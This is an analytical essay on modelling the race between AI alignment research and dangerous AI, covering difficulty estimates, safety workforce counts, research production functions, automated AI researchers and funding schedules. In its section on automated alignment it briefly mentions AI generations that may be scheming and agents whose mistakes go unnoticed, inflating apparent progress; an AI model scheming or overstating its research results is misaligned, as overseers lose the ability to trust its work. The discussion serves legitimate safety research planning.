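Olah's labels have no numbers. One commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* suggested reading the axis as person-hours of total effort, and a 2026 post attempts roughly this in person-years, using AI models' estimates of the effort behind each label. The steam engine estimate is 15,000 to 30,000 person-years and covers only safety work, from about 1700 to 1900. Apollo, including the rocketry that led up to it, took about 3.3 to 3.7 million. Alignment has received between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years so far, with a central estimate of 10,000.

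The running example takes today's stock to be 10,000 person-years. Olah's steam-engine difficulty is 1.5 to 3 times that, which the growing stock would reach in about two to four years. Apollo-level difficulty is about 350 times today's stock and would take 23 years to reach. WIDE therefore covers the whole range from a nearly finished job to Apollo-level difficulty, while NARROW makes Apollo-level difficulty very unlikely.

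The estimates are rough. Two AI models, asked about the same alignment work, gave ranges that barely overlapped. The full range for past work spans a factor of 7.5, equivalent to eight years of growth at 25% a year, so the answer to whether alignment will be ready in time could depend on how one counts the people already working on it.

The effort scale also fails to capture the difficulty of P versus NP. Mathematicians have put only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into the problem, and the post guesses that solving it will take 6,000 to 60,000 in total, roughly the same range as steam-engine safety and far less than Apollo. P versus NP is hard because it seems to require new ideas that few people are able to look for. If alignment is similar, most current work adds nothing to the relevant stock, and a government can't fix that by funding more of the same work. A modeller would have to count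 only the relevant research, and nobody can yet tell which research that is.

The post describes alignment as probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo. It estimates that the field is about 10% of the way there, or perhaps 20% excluding the laborious final checking, and calls this a gut feeling. If the field grows 20% a year, the total work done would multiply by about 2.5 in five years, reaching 25% or 50% of what is needed. The post therefore concludes that the work will "very likely not" be done in time if AGI is five years away. Immediately raising the growth rate to 50% would bring the total to about 40% or 80%. The gain is modest because a larger workforce needs years to build up a larger stock of research.

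In the running example, if the work is 10% done, the threshold is ten times today's stock, which the stock reaches after nine years. If it is 20% done, the threshold is five times today's stock, which the stock reaches after six and a half years. The post's estimate is therefore close to the middle of NARROW, but a gut feeling about how much work is left can't justify NARROW's small spread.

Developers might know enough to align a superintelligent system and still cause a catastrophe. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, neglected to give it brakes and allegedly drove it into a wall. The essay argues that developers of a superintelligent system might get no second attempt, or might rush ahead without doing the comparatively easy safety work. Its author puts the chance of extinction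 from misaligned AI at 10% even if alignment is easy and existing methods carry over to superintelligence. A complete model would therefore add a term for failure after R(t) has passed D.

### Whether alignment has a finish line

Some researchers object to the idea of a threshold. Engineers, for example, built a rocket that reached the moon without first "solving" rocketry. When Cotton-Barratt's method appeared on the forum LessWrong as *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a commenter asked whether all-or-nothing success was a realistic picture of technical progress. Even people who accept a threshold may have different ones in mind. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it, handling it, solving it forever and solving it completely, each of which could have its own threshold.

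One reply is to replace the threshold with a smooth curve. Let s(r) be the chance that developers keep control of dangerous AI when the research stock is r. The chance of losing control is then ∫ p(t) [1 − s(R(t))] dt, which has the same form as before, with s in place of F_D. In the running example, the 36% under WIDE can then be read as the chance that ten more years of research prove good enough.

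*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses a smooth curve of this kind. The chance of aligned AGI starts near zero with no safety research and approaches certainty as the research time τ grows, but each extra year adds less than the one before. One such curve is 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is a learning rate. Cotton-Barratt's Pareto distribution produces the same curve when the stock grows exponentially, with λ equal to α times the growth rate. Under WIDE, each year adds the same amount, while under NARROW the yearly gain rises until year 10 and then falls.

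A threshold and a smooth curve can imply the same chance of controlling a single dangerous system but different chances of controlling several. Suppose developers deploy two equally dangerous systems, each with a 50% chance of staying under control. If the uncertainty is about where a fixed threshold lies, success with one system shows that the research was sufficient for both, so the chance of controlling both is 50%. If each deployment succeeds or fails independently, the chance is 25%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses no threshold and models research as building up protection against a continuing hazard.

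Progress can also be gradual because alignment consists of many problems. Cotton-Barratt shows that if a field's problems vary widely in difficulty, and the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable, each doubling of effort yields a similar benefit. Actual progress, not just expected progress, is then roughly logarithmic in effort. The argument fails if one discovery matters far more than the rest, as it might if nearly all the danger comes from systems too clever for people to supervise.

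Another reply keeps the threshold but lets it rise with capability. *AI safety tax dynamics* examines how the investment needed for safety varies with the power of the technology. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, written in 2023, ranks levels of difficulty by which technique would be enough. It placed GPT-4 between levels 2 and 3, where training on human or AI feedback is enough, and said that GPT-4's successor might need level 5, where AI systems help with research on overseeing them. On this view, alignment means keeping the available techniques ahead of what the newest systems require. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, likewise wants developers to use AI labour to extend the safety range fast enough that the capability frontier never passes it.

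In the running example, suppose the threshold rises at a rate h, so that the research needed in year t is D × exp(ht). The stock is sufficient when D is at most exp((0.25 − h)t), so only the difference between the two growth rates matters. If the threshold rises 10% a year, the chance that research is sufficient in year 10 falls from 36% to 22% under WIDE and from 50% to 16% under NARROW. If the threshold rises faster than 25% a year, the stock falls further behind every year, and a later arrival date no longer helps. A pause in capabilities would still help, because it would stop the threshold from rising while research continued.

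## The alignment workforce and its projected growth

The research stock grows because people work on alignment, so a modeller can estimate its growth from a headcount. The modeller counts today's researchers, fits a growth rate to past counts, projects the headcount N(t) forward and adds up the area under the curve. Over the next T years the stock gains ∫ N(t) dt researcher-years, taken from 0 to T. If the headcount starts at N₀ and grows exponentially at a continuous rate k, that comes to

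N₀ × [exp(kT) − 1] / k.

The formula is easy to use, but N₀ and k are both hard to find.

### Counting the researchers

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that the equivalent of 300 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, raised the figures to about 600 and 500. He lists the organisations he knows of and makes an intuitive guess at the size of each after looking at its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. His technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 full-time equivalents, and an exponential curve fitted to the years since 2010 grows 21% a year.

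That growth rate is probably too low. For simplicity, McAleese gave every organisation its 2025 headcount in every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers since 2010. The curve therefore reflects the founding of new organisations but not the growth of existing ones. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 researchers. The model's figure is about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high. Growth from 30 people to 604 in ten years would be 35% a year. McAleese's own two counts, 300 and 604, imply 26% a year, though the second list covers more organisations and some of the increase comes from better counting.

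The size of the workforce is uncertain too. Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years always go up, and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% above the current count. The method also misses company staff who work on safety only some of the time. However, the data also included a double count, with Apart Research listed once with 10 people and once with 40. Correcting an undercount that is the same proportion every year would raise N₀ without changing the growth rate.

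Governance staff are harder to count. McAleese's list has 49 non-technical organisations and 500 people, while the EA Forum version of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* has 45 and 489. He says that a straight line fits their growth well and also that they grow about 30% a year, but linear growth means a falling percentage rate. His two snapshots, of 100 and 500 people, imply growth of 71% a year, much of which must be due to who was included in the second list. A race model should in any case exclude these people from the research stock, because their work doesn't bring a technical solution closer, although it may delay dangerous AI or persuade developers to use what researchers find. Including them would nearly double N₀.

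Estimates of the workforce depend even more on how much academic research they include. *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, combined three estimates of the number of technical researchers. A database of organisations gave an average of 196, an adapted version of McAleese's 2022 list gave 267, and a method that also estimated the relevant share of academic work gave 580, with a 90% interval from 125 to 1,848. The geometric mean of the three is a little over 300. Adding about 100 people in governance and strategy gave a total of around 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. The interval for support staff ran from 2 to 2,357.

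### Partial figures for 2026

The newer figures cover only parts of the field. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. That suggests a few hundred people, which is compatible with McAleese's count, but it doesn't give a growth rate.

Reorganisations make company staff difficult to count. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI dissolved its six-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and spread the members across research and product teams. They may still do safety work, but they no longer appear on a safety team's page.

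Fellowship programmes, which train new researchers for a few months, publish more numbers. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that about 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 round. MATS places some 120 fellows with 100 mentors in each cohort. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships this year.

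The fellowship numbers are hard to reconcile with the headcount. At 21% a year, a field of 604 people gains 127 in its first year. Chris Clay, in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, found that 80% of the alumni in a dataset of more than 600 now work in AI safety. If 80% of 2,000 new graduates did the same, 1,600 people would join the field in one year, more than all the technical and governance staff McAleese counted. Some people attend several fellowships, which explains part of the gap. Clay also looked mainly at advanced programmes and only at alumni who mention them on LinkedIn, and warns that the coding was quick and subjective. But McAleese's count may also be much too low.

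Adding fellowship placements to a projected headcount also double-counts them, because the past growth behind the projection already includes them. A new programme adds a researcher only if that person would not have entered the field anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. At MATS, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have entered the field without the programme.

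### Five years and fifteen

The table shows three projections from McAleese's figure of 604 technical researchers. The workforce grows by 127 people a year in the linear projection and by 21% a year in the exponential one.

| Growth of the workforce | Researcher-years in 5 years | Researcher-years in 15 years | Headcount after 15 years | Share of the 15-year total done in the last 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
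| Constant | 3,020 | 9,060 | 604 | 33% |
| Linear | 4,600 | 23,300 | 2,500 | 47% |
| Exponential | 5,050 | 52,100 | 10,500 | 65% |

Over five years, linear and exponential growth in the workforce produce similar amounts of research. Over fifteen years, exponential growth produces more than twice as much as linear growth and nearly six times as much as a constant workforce. At 21% a year the workforce doubles every 3.6 years, so about half of the total research is done in the last 3.6 years.

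An early arrival therefore removes the most productive years. If dangerous AI arrives in year 10 instead of year 15, a constant workforce loses a third of its planned research and an exponentially growing one loses 65%. If it arrives in year 5, the exponential workforce will have done less than 10% of the research it would have done by year 15. Optimism based on the fifteen-year total relies mostly on researchers who haven't joined the field yet.

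The growth rate has the same lopsided effect. Raising it from 21% to 35% increases the five-year total by 39%, to 7,000, but more than triples the fifteen-year total, to about 179,000. By year fifteen the field would employ 54,000 people, a projection that can't be checked against a list of 67 organisations.

A model also needs an estimate of the research done so far. If the workforce has always grown at the same exponential rate, the past total is N₀/k, or about 3,200 researcher-years for 604 people and 21% growth a year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, similarly set their model's starting stock by assuming that research spending began in 2005 and grew 25% a year. Cook says he thought about each input for at least five minutes, and for some inputs no longer than that.

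A mismatch between the stock and the headcount can substantially change the estimated chance of a solution. The running example's stock of 10,000 person-years, growing at 25% a year, implies that 2,500 people are at work today, four times McAleese's technical count. If the stock is 10,000 but only 604 people are adding to it, it grows by about 6% in the first year, and the chance of a solution within five years under WIDE falls from 18% to 6%. Modellers should therefore use the same definition of safety research for both the stock and the headcount.

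### Quality-adjusted research years

Counting researcher-years gives a new student the same weight as a leading scientist. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, instead uses quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) in its models of programmes that bring people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, working at peak productivity on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

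For each participant, CAIS adds up the QARYs over a career:

QARYs = E × A × ∫ L(t) V(t) P(t) D(t) S(t) dt, from year 0 to year 60.

E is scientist-equivalence, the value of an hour of this person's type of work compared with a scientist's. It is 10 for a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student. A is ability. Inside the integral, L is the amount of research labour, V is the relevance of the topic, P is productivity compared with the person's peak, D is a discount for later work, and S is the probability that the person is still working in AI. A programme's benefit is the expected total with it minus the expected total without it.

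CAIS starts with a simple case, a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would then work on adversarial robustness from year 2 to year 60 instead of on something irrelevant to safety. Each student contributes 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6, or 58 per million dollars.

That case leaves out the discount CAIS applies to future research, which it values 20% less for each year of delay. At that rate, 58 years of work starting in year 2 are worth 2.9 years of work today, so the programme's benefit falls from 11.6 QARYs to about 0.6. In the full models, the combined adjustments for productivity, people leaving AI andathe delay before work is done cut the estimates by a factor of 20 to 70. Research stipends for undergraduates drop from 18,000 QARYs per million dollars to 340, and the Atlas Fellowship, a costly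 programme for high-school students, drops from 340 to 4.7.

A race model should leave out the discount D, which CAIS justifies partly by the possibility that AI arrives soon and partly by the way early work helps a young field grow. The model's arrival distribution already accounts for the first reason and its projected workforce growth accounts for the second, so including D would count both twice.

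The other weights are useful when the make-up of the workforce changes. If it stays the same, each year's research gets the same average weight, which cancels when the stock of research is measured as a multiple of today's stock. Suppose instead that the present 604 researchers all count as scientists and each newcomer counts as a tenth of one. Over five years, exponential growth then adds about 200 scientist-years to the 3,020 from existing staff, rather than the 2,030 it would add if newcomers counted fully.

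The weights used to calculate quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) are mostly opinions. CAIS took its inputs from surveys of practitioners and its own staff's judgment, and calls them first-pass guesses. It rates research on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, and in one comparison it assumes that a funder can find a scientist with ten times the average ability. A year of that scientist's work on trojans then counts as 84 QARYs, but would count as about 8 if the two topics were rated equally.

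### Limits on growth

New researchers need supervision, and few people are experienced enough to provide it. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that technical organisations often can't take on talented junior researchers even when they have the money. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the quality of the work suffers.

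Fast growth makes this shortage worse. Suppose researchers need five years of experience before they can supervise others, and ignore departures and senior hires from other fields. At 21% annual growth, 39% of the workforce has that experience, and each senior researcher must take on about one newcomer every two years. At 35%, only 22% are senior, and each must take on about three newcomers every two years.

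Willing mentors may not be the main shortage everywhere. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS accepted all of its prospective mentors in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. The acceptance rate for fellows fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS could apparently have taken on more mentors. The shortage may instead be of people good enough to set a research agenda, or of employers who can offer years of supervision rather than a few months.

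Limited funding could also slow growth. Cook and Corlouer expected the funds of the effective altruism movement, then a major source of money for AI safety, to grow 20% a year at first and slow to 8.5% within a decade. If McAleese's workforce followed that path, with the growth rate falling steadily over ten years, it would do about 4,900 researcher-years of work in five years and 30,000 in fifteen. The slowdown reduces the five-year total by 3% and the fifteen-year total by 42%. This projection assumes that the funds were secure, but $17 billion of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after they published. AI companies now pay for safety research too, so philanthropic funding no longer strictly limits the workforce's growth.

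If 10% of researchers leave safety work each year, the field has to hire new researchers equal to 31% of its workforce annually to grow by 21%. If 20% left and hiring stayed at 31%, growth would fall to 11%, and the fifteen-year total would fall from 52,100 researcher-years to 21,900.

There is little evidence on how often safety researchers leave for capabilities work. 苗 counts six senior safety leaders who left OpenAI within two years. The article gives destinations for four of them: two joined Anthropic's alignment work and two went to safety nonprofits. Counting departures from OpenAI alone would treat these four as losses, even though they stayed in the field. The pull of capabilities work may still be strong, since a reader of McAleese's analysis estimated that the capabilities workforce grows 30% to 40% a year. If it grew 35% a year and the safety workforce grew 21%, the number of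 safety researchers per capabilities researcher would fall by two thirds in ten years.

The field's growth may also depend on when dangerous AI arrives. People will probably see signs that AI is about to become dangerous, and funders and researchers may then hurry into the field. If they do, a model that uses the same growth curve for every arrival date will underestimate the research done before an early arrival. But shorter timelines make it less worthwhile to train students who need years to become productive. Employers interviewed by MATS Research expect demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of the work junior staff do. If that happens, headcount will become a poorer measure of how much research is being done.

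A modeller can assume that the workforce grows faster if AI is expected sooner. If the prospect of AI in five years raised growth from 21% to 50% a year, the workforce would complete 9,800 researcher-years by then instead of 5,050. At 21% growth, it would complete 52,100 researcher-years in fifteen years. To complete as many in those five years, it would have to grow by 137% a year and reach about 46,000 people.

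## How labour, compute and time become alignment progress

A production function is a formula for how labour, money, compute and time turn into research. The workforce projections rest on the simplest version, dR/dt = N, which treats every researcher-year as an equal step towards a solution. The research stock R grows at a rate equal to the headcount N, so twice as many people produce twice as much research in the same time, however large the field already is.

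### Diminishing returns

Doubling a field's budget probably less than doubles its results, because funders tend to support the most promising projects first and some later hires will duplicate others' work. Modellers usually represent this with an exponent below one, as in dR/dt = x^η, where R is accumulated research and x is yearly spending. Cook, in his model with Corlouer, sets η at 0.3, with a 90% range from 0.1 to 0.6. At 0.3, doubling spending multiplies yearly output by 1.23, and doubling output takes about ten times the money.

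The value of 0.3 is a guess. It implies that the best 20% of spending produces about 60% of the progress, which Cook suggests checking against citations, researchers' output or readers' votes on the Alignment Forum. But such data would only show how unequal projects are. If funders can't tell in advance which projects will be best, a larger budget buys more of the same mixture, and returns diminish much less than the inequality implies.

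If spending grows 25% a year, as the stock does in the running example, and η is 0.3, yearly output grows by only 7.5% (0.3 × 25%), and the stock eventually grows at the same rate. Each year then adds about 1.1 percentage points to the chance of a solution under the WIDE difficulty distribution, instead of 3.6. The ten-year chance falls from 36% to 11% under WIDE, and from 50% to 4% under NARROW.

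Those lower figures are right only if the difficulty threshold measures results. The estimates for the steam engine and Apollo were in person-years, and Apollo's engineers faced diminishing returns too. A modeller who takes the threshold from such a comparison should also leave the stock in person-years, because applying η to the stock alone would count diminishing returns twice.

### Past research and its decay

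Cook and Corlouer use a fuller equation, which also allows for the effects of earlier research:

dR/dt = x^η R^α + λR.

The exponent α (alpha) describes how the existing stock affects how easy it is to add to it. It is positive if earlier results split the problem into parts that many people can work on, or attract more talented people. It is negative if progress comes to depend on a few problems that hardly anyone can solve, or if newcomers must learn more and more before they can contribute. The rate λ (lambda) is negative when old research loses its value.

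| Parameter | Cook's value | 90% range | What the range implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| η, returns to spending | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | Doubling spending multiplies new output by 1.07 to 1.52 |
| α, effect of past research | 0 | −1.5 to 1 | Doubling the stock multiplies new output by 0.35 to 2 |
| λ, yearly change in the value of old research | −0.03 | −0.2 to −0.01 | Half of the old research loses its value in 3.5 to 69 years |

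All three are Cook's personal guesses. He chose zero for α because he couldn't tell whether the helpful or the harmful effects of past research were stronger. The stock's growth depends heavily on α. If spending grows at a rate g and α is below 1, the stock's growth rate settles at ηg/(1 − α). With η at 0.3 and spending growth of 25%, that is 3% a year in a pessimistic case where α is −1.5, and 15% in an optimistic one where α is 0.5. Under WIDE, a year of research would add 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a solution in the pessimistic case and 2.2 in the optimistic one. If α is 1, the growth rate keeps rising.

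To estimate λ, Cook asked how much of the research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. He guessed between 1% and 30%, but spread the loss over 38 years instead of 28. Over 28 years, his guess implies that such research loses between 4% and 16% of its value a year, so his choice of 3% is more optimistic than his own reasoning supports. A rate of 3% may still suit the stock of safety research as a whole, since some of it doesn't depend on any particular kind of model.

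While spending grows steadily, decay shrinks the present and future stocks in the same proportion, so it has little effect on a model that measures everything in multiples of today's stock. Decay matters much more if spending stops growing, because the stock then approaches a ceiling at which new results only replace those that go out of date. If spending had long grown 25% a year and froze today, Cook's central values would put the ceiling at 3.5 times today's stock. Under WIDE, the chance of a solution could then never exceed 18%, however late dangerous AI arrived. If research lost 20% of its value a year, that maximum chance would be under 5%.

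### Compute

Researchers who train models and test fixes on them need computer chips, so hiring more researchers may achieve little if chips are scarce. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models capability research with a formula in which compute and labour can partly replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily.

Suppose compute and labour start out equally important, and a company increases its research labour tenfold without adding compute. If the two are perfect substitutes, output rises 5.5-fold. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 it rises 3.2-fold, and with an elasticity of 0.5 only 1.8-fold. At 0.5, no amount of extra labour could more than double output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) warns that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back AI research.

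The elasticity could differ between alignment and capability research, and it surely varies within alignment research. A theorist needs far less compute than someone testing a training method on large models.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, leaves labour out and makes learning depend on s, the share of a company's compute that goes to safety research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses this formula for the speed of learning:

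y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (s/s₀)^0.5.

Here s₀ is the usual safety share, which Gan sets at 5%, and y equals 1 at that share. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns by studying the models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If safety research took over the compute that Gan's company normally spends on capability research, its share would rise to 55% and learning would be 2.16 times as fast. Even if safety research got all the compute, 20 times its usual share, learning would be only 2.74 times as fast.

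Gan made up the formula's parameters for illustration. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which uses the same formula, acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. If the exponent were 0.2 instead of 0.5, putting all compute into safety would make learning only 1.41 times as fast. The 5% share has a little more support. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. The estimate relied on rough labels, and research uses only part of the company's compute.

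Using the share of compute instead of the amount also matters. Gan assumes that a company's total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share provides four times as much compute after a year. Under the formula, the extra compute doesn't speed up learning. If the compute-dependent half grew with the square root of the amount instead, learning would be 50% faster after a year at the same share.

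### Work that has to happen in order

None of these formulas sets a minimum time for research. With enough money, the stock in Cook and Corlouer's equation could reach any size within a week. Cook and Corlouer use a negative α to represent serial research, in which each step has to wait for the one before, but this only makes speed more expensive.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *A note about differential technological development* that calendar time is the scarcest resource in alignment. His toy model has 1,000 person-years of work. A large enough workforce could do 900 of them in five years, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away and something brings it forward by two years, the research fails because those four pieces are unfinished, even if the 900 person-years are complete.

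Soares thinks that observing how models behave is the easiest work to divide among many people, and that finding the right concepts is the hardest. He argues that scientific fields often form around slightly wrong ideas, and that it can take a new generation to learn those ideas well enough to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years of intense work just before AGI won't be enough.

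Cook makes a similar assumption about the last months before AGI, when he expects only a few highly skilled people, perhaps inside the leading company, could contribute. He lowers η to 0.05 for this period, so ten times the money produces only 12% more research.

In the earlier example, 300 people need to complete 3,000 researcher-years of work. Suppose this work also has a serial minimum of eight years, and the chance that dangerous AI arrives is 2% within one year, 10% within five, 22% within eight and 30% within ten.

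| Researchers | Finish with no minimum | Chance of being late | Finish with an eight-year minimum | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 years | 30% | 10 years | 30% |
| 600 | 5 years | 10% | 8 years | 22% |
| 3,000 | 1 year | 2% | 8 years | 22% |

With the minimum, the first 75 extra researchers cut the time to finish from ten years to eight, and further hiring does not shorten it. If AI arrives within eight years, no amount of extra labour is enough. Starting the serial work sooner, or delaying AI, could still help.

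The eight-year figure is invented, and nobody knows whether alignment has such a minimum, but a modeller can assign it a probability. If there is a 50% chance of an eight-year minimum and a 50% chance of none, WIDE's chance of a solution within five years falls from 18% to 9%. Doubling the stock by then adds five percentage points instead of ten.

One reply to Soares is that extra people can start new lines of research, even if they can't speed up the existing ones. Suppose each line would take between 10 and 30 years to succeed, with every length equally likely. A single line takes 20 years on average, but the fastest of four takes 14 and the fastest of nine takes 12. The gains shrink quickly and can never bring the time below ten years. The gains also depend on the new researchers trying something different.

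A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering work is much easier to divide, citing rapid wartime progress. Another replied that alignment wasn't yet a well-defined engineering problem. Once someone finds a workable framework, many engineers could build on it in parallel. The length of the serial minimum therefore depends partly on whether alignment still needs a new theory or can succeed by improving current methods.

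### Measuring the returns to AI labour

AI agents make it easier to measure the returns to research labour because experimenters can run the same project with one agent or with eight. *AIRA_2* (2026) tested this on 30 machine-learning competitions, giving each agent its own chip and ranking the results against the original entrants. After 24 hours, one agent reached the 57th percentile on average, four reached the 71st and eight reached the 72nd. Switching the eight agents to a newer AI model raised the result to the 82nd percentile, a much larger gain than going from four agents to eight.

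In the same experiment, eight agents working for three hours did about as well as one working for 24, which suggests that this kind of engineering can be split among parallel agents with little loss. But eight agents that couldn't build on one another's results soon stopped improving, at about the level a single agent eventually reached. These percentiles can't provide a value for η in alignment, because they don't measure a stock of research and the competitions weren't about safety.

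Two experiments at Anthropic tested agents on alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

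The agents made faster progress when each began with a different research direction. When they chose their own directions, they converged on a few approaches, which weakens the argument that more researchers will open more lines of research. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's production training system and found no significant improvement. An agent can therefore make rapid progress on a test while adding much less to the research that developers can use.

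Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten problems that researchers can already measure, including deception and invented facts. They also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing a method. The agents searched for about six hours on average, and their best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems that received one. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

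An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. If their hours were equally valuable, the same money would buy about 37 times as much labour. With Cook's η of 0.3, that would triple yearly output. The low end of his range would multiply output by 1.4, and the high end by almost 9. These estimates are generous because the $4 doesn't include the chips on which the agents run experiments.

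Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a more demanding test, in which a weaker Claude model worked on an early version of a stronger one. Within 60 hours, the weaker model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the test covered only ten chosen problems. Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and it did not check whether the fixes would survive extensive further training.

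If agents can do only the measurable part of alignment, the rest limits how much they speed up the whole. Suppose 80% of the remaining work is measurable and agents finish it almost at once. If the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up at most fivefold. Wen and colleagues hope that handing over the measurable work will free people for the vaguer problems, which would raise that limit. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent's mistakes may go unnoticed on tasks that people can't judge well, so the apparent stock of research could grow faster than the real one.

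Developers may also have to use AI researchers in sequence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a programme in which each generation of AI helps people align the next one and estimate the probability that the new one is scheming. The first generation has to be trustworthy from the start, and each later one can start only after the previous one has finished. If a developer needs four rounds and each takes six months, the programme takes two years, however many agents work on it.

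## Spending on safety when the arrival date is uncertain

A funder may still hold most of its money when dangerous AI arrives if it spends slowly, or run out years too early if it spends quickly. Cook and Corlouer built their 2022 model to find the best spending rate. It is a complete race model that takes a funder's starting balance and calculates a probability of success. Their research equation, which includes diminishing returns and decay, is one part of it.

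### From money to a probability of success

A single funder controls all the money available for reducing AI risk. The balance M earns interest at a rate r(t) and falls by whatever the funder spends each year on research, x_R, and on influence, x_I:

dM/dt = r(t)M − x_R − x_I.

Influence is the funder's control over how AGI gets built, whether through friendships with developers or through new laws. Cook assumes that half of it disappears every 2.8 years, which is a reason to buy it late, but that waiting makes it more expensive because of competition. By his estimate, a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and will eventually buy only 2% as much.

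Research R and influence I combine into what Cook and Corlouer call preparedness:

S = [γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ measures how easily research and influence can replace each other. If ρ is 1, a funder can do without either one. If ρ is far below zero, whichever is scarcer limits preparedness. Cook chose 0.3 because he thinks alignment is mainly a technical problem but can't be solved in practice without influencing developers.

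If AGI arrives at time t, the probability of success is

Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This is an S-curve. S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steeply the curve rises. (The technical appendix omits the reciprocal by mistake, which would give probabilities above 1 that fall as preparedness rises.) The funder chooses a spending schedule to maximise

U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt,

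where p(t) is the arrival distribution and d is a discount rate of 2% a year, mainly for the risk that some other catastrophe makes the work irrelevant. With d at zero, U would simply be the overall chance of success.

Cook and Corlouer look for the best schedule using optimal control theory, the mathematics of controlling a system over time. In the best schedule, the last dollar at every date does equal good whether the funder spends it on research, spends it on influence or saves it. Its value in each use depends on everything the funder does later, so a computer must adjust the whole schedule at once. The schedule must begin with today's stocks and end with no money left. The method sometimes finds a schedule that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

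### How fast to spend

The table shows the best average annual spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a percentage of the funder's money. In each case, about half of the spending goes to research and half to influence.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Steepness (l) | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 25% | 18% | 15% |
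| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

The figures for hard alignment are approximate. Cook and Corlouer give both 5% and 6.5% for a 2050 median, and 9% in another passage. They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3% a year.

When the safety problem is harder, the funder should spend faster if AGI is near and slower if it is far away. The S-curve relating preparedness to the chance of success can explain why the effect reverses. In the easy case, the funder needs about 5.5 more units of preparedness to reach a 50% chance of success, and the first unit adds nearly four percentage points. In the hard case, the funder needs about 64 more units, and the first adds only 0.2 points. But the hard curve gets more than six times steeper by the 50% point, while the easy curve gets only a third steeper.

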